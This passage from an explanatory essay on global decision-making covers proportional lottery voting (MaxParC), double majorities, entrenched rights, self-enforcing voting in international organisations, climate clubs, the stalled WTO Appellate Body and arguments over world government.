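When everyone gives B a 10, the first ballot in the sorted pile has none before it, so it counts as approving B, and so do all the rest. B then has 100 approvals to X1's 55 and wins whichever ballot is drawn. If the third faction refuses, its 15 zeros go to the front of the pile. The next ballot then has 15% of the ballots before it, which exceeds its rating of 10, so no ballot counts as approving B. If the other 85 voters rate B at 20 instead, their ballots do count as approving it, and only the third faction's share of the probability goes to X3.

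So the third faction loses heavily by refusing in one case and gains 6 points in the other. The others need to rate B high enough that it survives a few refusals, but not so high that a whole faction gains by refusing. If everybody rated B at just 1, no group could gain by changing its ballots together, which Heitzig and colleagues prove for a similar case with three factions. But then one person could undo the compromise for all hundred, as under consensus.

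After a refusal, however, the group holds a lottery instead of keeping the status quo. This helps the second faction resist C. Under consensus it accepts C, worth 35, because Q is worth only 30. Under MaxParC the lottery is worth 35.5, so it can rate C at 0 and hold out for B. The third faction is worse off, because its fallback drops from 50 under the status quo to 18 under the lottery. Defenders of the status quo therefore have less power under MaxParC, even when they have good reason to defend it.

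### Two and a half million simulated votes

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) compares ten voting methods across 2,587,812 simulated decisions. Each decision involved 9 to 999 voters and three to nine options. Some voters were honest, some lazy and some strategic, and many could change their ballots after seeing how the count was going.

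The 2024 paper measures satisfaction on a scale from 0% for a voter's least favourite option to 100% for their favourite. Four common methods, including ordinary plurality voting, averaged about 67%. MaxParC and the Nash Lottery averaged 61%, and drawing a random ballot averaged 57%. MaxParC relied less on chance than the Nash Lottery. Its most likely winner had a 69% chance on average, compared with 56% for the Nash Lottery. But one option was certain to win under MaxParC in only about 19% of the decisions, so compromises as widely acceptable as B were uncommon.

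The ordinary methods also produced somewhat higher average welfare, although this depended on how the simulation generated people's preferences. The lotteries did better when preferences had no pattern and the measure of welfare penalised inequality. They did worse when voters and options had positions in a space of possible policies, because an option near the middle then suited most people better than a lottery. Heitzig and colleagues compared these losses with the inequality under range voting, in which the option with the highest total rating wins. In more than three quarters of the decisions, the welfare gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the average loss from switching to MaxParC.

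That comparison favors lotteries more than it may appear to, because it uses each person's expected value before the draw. Two people with equal chances count as equal, even though one of them is about to lose. This is reasonable for a long series of similar decisions, because luck tends to even out. For a single decision, it is reasonable only if a fair chance of winning is itself worth something to the loser, as Diamond thought it was for two patients who need the same medicine.

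Heitzig and colleagues also ran an experiment with 616 people recruited online. Groups of five voted on how to divide small sums of money, eight times by plurality and eight times with MaxParC. When participants could then choose a method, 32% chose MaxParC. Purely self-interested players who understood both methods would have chosen it about 45% of the time. Over 68% agreed that MaxParC was fair, and average earnings were almost the same under both methods. Computer players filled empty places in about half of the rounds.

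Participants who were usually in the majority were more likely to choose plurality. Any group will have difficulty adopting MaxParC, because the people who would lose power can usually outvote the rest.

### When there is only one draw

Heitzig and colleagues recommend their methods for frequent decisions that are not momentous. Heitzig and Simmons give the example of a married couple. Few people would toss a coin once to decide which spouse should rule the household for good, but tossing one over many small disagreements is less objectionable. Global decisions are often rare, important and hard to reverse, so they are poor candidates for a lottery.

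Proportional power also gives small groups a chance to impose something terrible. If 1% of voters insist on an option that would ruin everyone else, it has a 1% chance of winning. Over a hundred such decisions, the chance that such an option wins at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. MaxParC cannot prevent this, because any group that refuses to compromise keeps its share of the probability.

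Heitzig and Simmons assume somebody has already removed any option that would break the law or violate basic rights. A group could use the approval-weighted veto core to remove those options, then hold a lottery among the rest. That would be much safer, but the same 1% would lose most of its power.

Heitzig and Simmons suggest that their methods could divide a budget or the seats in a parliament without a draw, giving each option a share of the money or seats instead of a chance of winning. A climate fund could spend 15% of its money as the third faction wants, but a global temperature limit cannot be divided this way.

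### Two majorities at once

Governments that want to protect minorities usually choose a simpler rule, such as a double majority. This requires a proposal to win two separate counts, as in the Montreal Protocol, which counts developing countries and other countries separately. If the hundred people required a majority within every faction, X1 would fail and B would pass. But eight of the third faction's fifteen members could then block any proposal, so the 15 people who profit from Q could again keep it.

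A double majority also requires someone to name the protected groups in advance. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and any 30 of them can petition to require substantial support from both unionists and nationalists for a decision. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but unionists blocked it with a petition. The founders had designed the rule to stop either community from dominating the other, but it did not protect gay people, who belonged to both. Moulin's veto avoids this problem because people who share an objection can join forces, whatever group they belong to.

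In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons (regions). This protects small cantons but does little to protect minorities spread across all of them. In 2009, a ban on building minarets passed with 57.5% of the vote and majorities in most cantons. Muslims made up roughly 5% of the population and were not a majority in any canton.

A world body could require approval by a majority of states that together contain a majority of the world's people. This would avoid the worst results of counting only states or only people, but a stateless people such as the Kurds would gain nothing from either count.

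### Rights beyond the reach of a vote

Entrenched rights protect even the smallest groups, because these rights do not depend on a group's size. The drafters of a constitution put certain matters beyond ordinary votes, and sometimes beyond any vote. For example, no majority may remove the guarantee of human dignity from Germany's constitution.

Suppose the hundred people had agreed beforehand that no decision may leave anybody with less than 20 points. This rules out X1, X2 and X3, however many people vote for them and however many copies somebody adds to the list, and leaves B, C and Q. A right like this can stop the first faction from ruining the others, but it does not ensure a fair division of the gains. C, which gives each member of the second faction 35 points, is still allowed.

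Somebody also has to set and interpret the limit. In 1940 the United States Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that schools could make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag against their beliefs. Three years later it reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Jehovah's Witnesses were too small a group to win a vote, and few of the rules above would have given them a veto. But the wording of the constitution was the same in both years, so the children's protection depended on how the judges interpreted it.

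The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that judges disagree about rights as much as other people do, and settle their disagreements by majority vote. He has a point, but a judge who gains nothing from a decision and does not need the majority's votes would probably still protect minorities more reliably than the majority would. Entrenching rights also makes mistakes harder to correct.

International law already includes some rights of this kind. The Universal Declaration does not mention minorities, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects their right to their own culture, religion and language. More than 170 states have joined it. The UN committee that monitors the covenant can find that a government has broken it, but cannot compel that government to comply.

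## Making a global decision hold without a world government

Like the UN committee, most international bodies cannot force a government to comply. Some governments will comply even with a decision they voted against, because they think they have a duty to. Others will comply only if it benefits them. A rule is self-enforcing if members obey it without an outside enforcer because doing so is in their own long-run interest.

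### When an outvoted member complies

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, work out which voting rules meet this test. In their model, governments face a series of joint actions, such as changing a common tariff, that work only if every member takes part. All members get the same benefit from a successful action, but their costs differ, and each government knows only its own. The governments vote on each action, and then each decides for itself whether to take part.

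Their example has two members and a benefit of 1. A member whose cost is 0.5 gains 0.5 from acting, while one whose cost is 1.2 loses 0.2. Suppose each member's cost is independently 0.5 or 1.2 with equal probability.

| Who favours acting | Chance | Average gain per member if they act |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0.5 |
| Only one | 50% | 0.15 |
| Neither | 25% | −0.2 |

Under unanimity, they act only when both are in favour, which is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 per member per period. If they act whenever at least one is in favour, each gets 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.2. Before they know who will be on which side, both should prefer the second rule.

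If there is only one vote, that rule fails, because an outvoted member is 0.2 better off staying out. Unanimity still works because nobody has to act at a loss.

Repeated votes change this. Suppose that after any breach the members never act together again. An outvoted member then has to weigh 0.2 now against 0.2 in every later period. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one, so the future is worth 0.2 × (δ + δ² + …), or 0.2 × δ/(1 − δ). This is at least 0.2 if δ is at least one half. Maggi and Morelli's general condition is

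*θ* − *B* ≤ *U* × δ/(1 − δ),

where *θ* is an opponent's cost, *B* is the benefit and *U* is the average gain per member per period under the rule. Putting in 1.2, 1 and 0.2 gives the same answer.

If δ is too low, unanimity is the best rule the members can keep. In a larger group, raising the required majority from 60% to 80% would not help, because an outvoted member would still save just as much by staying out.

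Whether a government's δ meets the threshold of one half depends on how often the members vote. A government that gives next year 90% of the weight of this year has a δ of 0.9 if votes are annual. If votes come once a decade, its δ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is below the threshold, so it will defect. Rare, major decisions are therefore the hardest to enforce this way. A government that expects to lose office soon also has less reason to care about later votes.

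The threat never to act together again is also rather extreme. If the two members instead returned to unanimity after a breach, a defector would lose only 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.075 per period, and δ would have to be at least 0.73. Maggi and Morelli suggest that a larger group could expel the offender and carry on, which is a more believable threat if the others can manage without that member.

They also predict how stakes, similarity and side payments affect compliance. The table applies each prediction to the two-member example.

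| Change to the example | Lowest δ at which an outvoted member complies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| An opponent's cost is 1.4 instead of 1.2 | 0.73 |
| The members agree three quarters of the time instead of half | 0.47 |
| A member that wins a vote pays the one that loses 0.1 | 0.33 |

Higher stakes make defection more tempting. If half the votes concern matters on which an opponent loses 1.4, and δ is between about 0.55 and 0.70, the members do best to require unanimity for those matters and a single vote for the rest. The EU similarly keeps unanimity for foreign policy.

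Members who usually agree gain less by giving up unanimity, but they can sustain a looser voting rule more easily because they have more to lose if cooperation ends. Side payments help too, although members must also be willing to pay them, and a supporter may vote no in the hope of receiving one.

Maggi and Morelli also predict that organisations will move from unanimity to majority voting and never back. The world trade system is a counterexample, because its members drifted from majority voting to consensus as former colonies joined. Maggi and Morelli assume in their model that nobody can foresee who will lose future votes, but the United States could foresee this quite well. They expect that members who would do better than others without the organisation would be harder to punish, and that the best self-enforcing rule might give a veto only to those members.

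*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extends the model to unequal members and derives a body much like the UN Security Council, in which some members take turns having a say. This result does little to justify the Council, because the derivation counts only the founders' welfare.

### Small or shallow treaties

In Maggi and Morelli's basic model, a member that stays out also loses the benefit. Climate change is harder, because a country that cuts nothing still gains from everyone else's cuts. The economist Scott Barrett has studied which treaties can hold when countries are tempted to let others make the cuts.

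*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) includes an example with five identical countries. If we apply it to emissions, a country pays 4 to make a cut, and every country, including that one, gains 3 from it. If all five cut, each gets 5 × 3 − 4 = 11. If one drops out, it gets 12 and the others get 8 each. The others could punish it by abandoning their own cuts, but they would then get nothing, so the threat is not believable.

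Other countries can leave for the same reason until only two remain, and those two get 2 each. If either left, the other would lose by cutting alone and would stop cutting, so both stay. The three outsiders get 6 each, and all five countries together get 22 of a possible 55.

In general, if a cut costs *c* and is worth *d* to every country, a treaty can keep all *N* countries only if *N* is at most 1 + *c*/*d*. The total gain from full cooperation is *N*(*dN* − *c*). A higher cost makes it easier to keep everyone in the treaty but reduces what the treaty is worth. For example, with a cost of 149 and a value of 1, 150 countries can all cooperate, but each gains only 1. With the numbers from the five-country example, 150 countries could gain 446 each, but only two would make cuts.

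Barrett gets the same result even if governments honor every agreement they sign, because they can still refuse to sign. So a better court would not solve the problem by itself. The model makes strong assumptions, including identical countries and an all-or-nothing choice, and it covers only full cooperation in detail. But Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reports that almost all studies of climate coalitions find them "either small or shallow".

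Barrett (2018) shows that governments will often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that few join, if they are somewhat less ready to leave than the usual theory assumes. Consensus on a weak text is therefore not necessarily a failure, but its drawbacks may grow with membership. Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, suggests that the world trade system became less effective at promoting trade as more countries joined, because its members decide by consensus.

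### Penalties for staying outside

William Nordhaus, an American economist, proposed changing the incentives with a club. Each member would make polluters pay at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton, through a tax or tradable permits. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, whether or not the goods have anything to do with carbon.

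Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods a year to the club. A 3% tariff would cost it up to $3 billion. If a carbon price of $25 a ton led it to cut 40 million tons, the cuts would cost roughly $0.5 billion, an average of $12.50 a ton, because the easiest cuts cost almost nothing and the hardest cost $25 a ton. The country would do better to join. At $50 it might cut twice as much, at a cost of $2 billion, and would still join. At $100, if its cuts doubled again, they would cost $8 billion, and it would rather pay the tariff.

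In Nordhaus's model of the world economy, a fairly low tariff similarly brings in many countries as long as the carbon price is no higher than about $50. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports his figure as a 3% tariff for a carbon price of $25. In a simpler version of the model without penalties, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the most efficient level. Later modelling supports the idea but also shows its limits. Bourany (2024) finds that a club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax.

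Nobody has yet tried a club of this kind. The Climate Club that the G7 governments founded in 2022 has no penalties. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods, but the charge depends on the emissions from making them and does not punish a country for staying out of an agreement. The best real-world evidence is the Montreal Protocol, whose members restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside it. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riders, and notes that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate had no such threat. But most industrial countries wanted to ban those chemicals even if nobody else did, which is not true of fossil fuels.

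Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, and outsiders may retaliate. A uniform penalty would be hard to reconcile with the trade rule that each WTO member must offer the others its lowest tariffs. The club would concentrate power, because its founders would choose both the carbon price and the penalty. Countries outside would face much the same choice as small countries did in 1991, when the two largest markets threatened to withdraw from the old trade agreement. The goal may be better this time, but a poor country that joins to escape a tariff may not have accepted that goal.

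### A court without judges

The WTO once had one of the strongest courts in international law. A panel would hear a dispute, and either side could appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body. The ruling became binding unless every government, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so the loser could no longer veto it. If the loser didn't comply, the WTO could allow the winner to raise tariffs against it.

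But governments appointed the Appellate Body's judges by ordinary consensus, with no fallback vote. The United States, arguing that the body had overstepped its powers, began blocking appointments. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal needs three. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the start of a new selection for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

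A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a court that is unable to hear cases, so the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that a WTO official counted 25 such appeals.

The system still partly works. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases by October. Members had brought 22 of them in the two years to March, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Governments also accepted five panel rulings without appealing and settled eight other disputes. Many governments presumably expect to bring their own cases one day, which gives them a reason to obey rulings they dislike, as in Maggi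 and Morelli's model.

In 2020, China, Brazil, the EU and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. Members promise to take appeals against each other to arbitrators instead. By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals. But it binds only those who join, and the United States has not. In November Brazil asked for a panel on American duties against its goods (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body.

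Even a working court might not have changed the outcome. In 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year in a dispute over online gambling. That sum is trivial for the American economy, and the dispute was still unsettled more than a decade later. Appointing judges by majority vote would have kept the Appellate Body running, but Antigua's market would still have been too small for closing it to put much pressure on the United States.

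### A power above the strongest state

A world government could solve this problem by force. In the two-member example, an outside enforcer would secure the gain of 0.2 however little the members cared about the future. But it could enforce a worse rule just as easily. If the first member gained control of the enforcer and decided alone, that member would get 0.25 per period and the second would get 0.075, compared with 0.125 for the second under unanimity.

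Without an enforcer, the second member would obey such a rule only if its δ were at least 0.73, compared with 0.5 for the equal rule. Maggi and Morelli prove that, in general, unequal rules are harder to sustain among members who start out equal. The lack of an enforcer therefore gives members some protection against domination, which a world government would remove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the debate over this trade-off back to Dante, who wanted a universal monarch because two equal rulers in a dispute need a judge above them. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a league of European princes with a permanent congress, whose members would jointly make war on any prince who defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan entirely rational but believed that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more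 harm at once than the league would prevent for ages.

In the best-known objection to world government, Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. His ideal was still a world republic of free and equal people, but he settled for a voluntary federation of states, each with a constitution that guaranteed its citizens' freedom.

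Scholars disagree about why Kant warned against a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he was objecting to creating one by conquest. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence, and that he feared what a world state would do once it existed. For Kant, despotism meant that the same people make the laws and carry them out. He hoped that public debate would gradually push rulers towards better government. On Fang's reading, a world state would weaken that pressure because its business would be too remote for most people to follow. It would also have no rivals, so its rulers would no longer need the wealth that comes from leaving people free.

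The argument about rivals is persuasive, but competition has also given governments reasons to conscript their citizens, censor them and spy on them.

Modern supporters of world government mostly want a federation with an elected parliament, courts and a constitution, and would leave many matters to national governments. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that only a world government can deal with problems such as war and ecological disaster. The political theorist Luis Cabrera wants just institutions with authority over states, and Jürgen Habermas has proposed three levels of government, with the highest responsible for peace and human rights. Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a single government may be more plausible and more desirable than people think.

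Critics reply that one vote among billions would mean very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the most obvious route to a world government, which is reforming the UN. The countries a world government would most need to restrain would therefore have to consent to its creation.

The case for a world government is strongest where one country's refusal could ruin everybody, as with nuclear war. It is much weaker for trade or development goals, where a failed agreement usually does less harm than an oppressive government that nobody can remove.

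### Safeguards and their price

Constitutional limits would need an enforcer too. A body strong enough to compel the United States or China might also be strong enough to ignore its own expiry date. The surest protection is to leave armies and taxes with the member states, so that the world body can act only with their help. But then it could not compel the strongest members if the others were unwilling to supply the troops and money.

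Dividing powers is the safeguard that follows most directly from Kant. One body would make the rules, another would judge disputes and a third would carry out the judgements, so that nobody who captured one body could impose a new goal alone. Each division also gives opponents another place to block a decision. The Appellate Body was independent of the governments it judged, but they could shut it down by refusing to appoint anyone. Giving judges long terms and letting them stay until a successor arrives would reduce this risk, though it would make bad judges harder to remove.

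The ability to leave protects people more directly. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects to a global state mainly because people could hardly escape it. Today, individuals can sometimes move to a better-governed country, and countries can leave most treaties. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, in 2020 and in 2026.

The drawback is that members have less reason to make sacrifices for one another. Suppose the two members in the example give the next period a weight of 0.6 if they are sure the agreement will continue. If there is a 20% chance that one of them will leave before then, the weight falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is below one half, so an outvoted member will no longer comply. A long notice period helps, because it stops a government from leaving just to avoid a particular decision.

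Exit also favours members with good alternatives to membership, and it protects a country only from the rules. If the remaining members decided to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a country that had left would still be affected.

Some treaties let members opt out of later additions. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, describes one treaty to which 20 substances had been added. Australia had accepted none of them, India eight and China 11. Opting out keeps in countries that might otherwise leave, but members' obligations increasingly differ.

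Expiry dates limit how long a bad decision can last, but they also weaken enforcement near the end. Suppose the two members know which vote will be their last, care about later votes almost as much as the present one, and would never act together again after a breach. In the last vote, an outvoted member has no future cooperation to lose, so it stays out. With one vote still to come, it would risk only 0.125, the value of a unanimous decision, to save 0.2, so it still stays out. With two votes to come, it would risk 0.25, so it complies. The last two decisions therefore require unanimity in practice, which is a minor limitation for a body that takes fifty decisions before it expires but a serious one if it takes only three.

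The end of the WTO's ban on customs duties for digital products shows a benefit and a drawback of expiry dates. Members agreed in 1998 not to tax products such as software downloads and e-books, and kept extending the ban for limited periods. Rich countries wanted to make it permanent, while some developing countries worried about lost revenue. The two sides failed to agree in Cameroon, and the ban lapsed on 30 March 2026. The expiry date kept the developing countries from being permanently bound by a choice made before most people had used the internet, but businesses lost a guarantee they had relied on for 28 years.

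Members can also review the goal itself while keeping it in force. In Cancún in 2010, governments agreed to hold global warming below 2°C and to consider later whether 1.5°C would be a better limit. Scientists and governments examined the question from 2013 to 2015, and the Paris Agreement then added the lower figure as an aim. The review let governments improve a goal they had chosen with less evidence, and they had a goal in force throughout. But a government that expects a review to loosen its obligations has a reason to delay, and companies may hesitate to build for a target that could change.

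A review also needs someone with the power to act on it. The UN Charter provided for a debate after ten years on whether to hold a conference to revise it. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it never has. All five permanent members, including any that stood to lose power, would have had to ratify any amendment.

Letting a large majority change the goal would avoid that deadlock, but the minority could then be held to a goal they never agreed to. To protect them, members could be allowed to leave without penalty whenever the goal changes. But those who left would probably include countries needed to reach the new goal.
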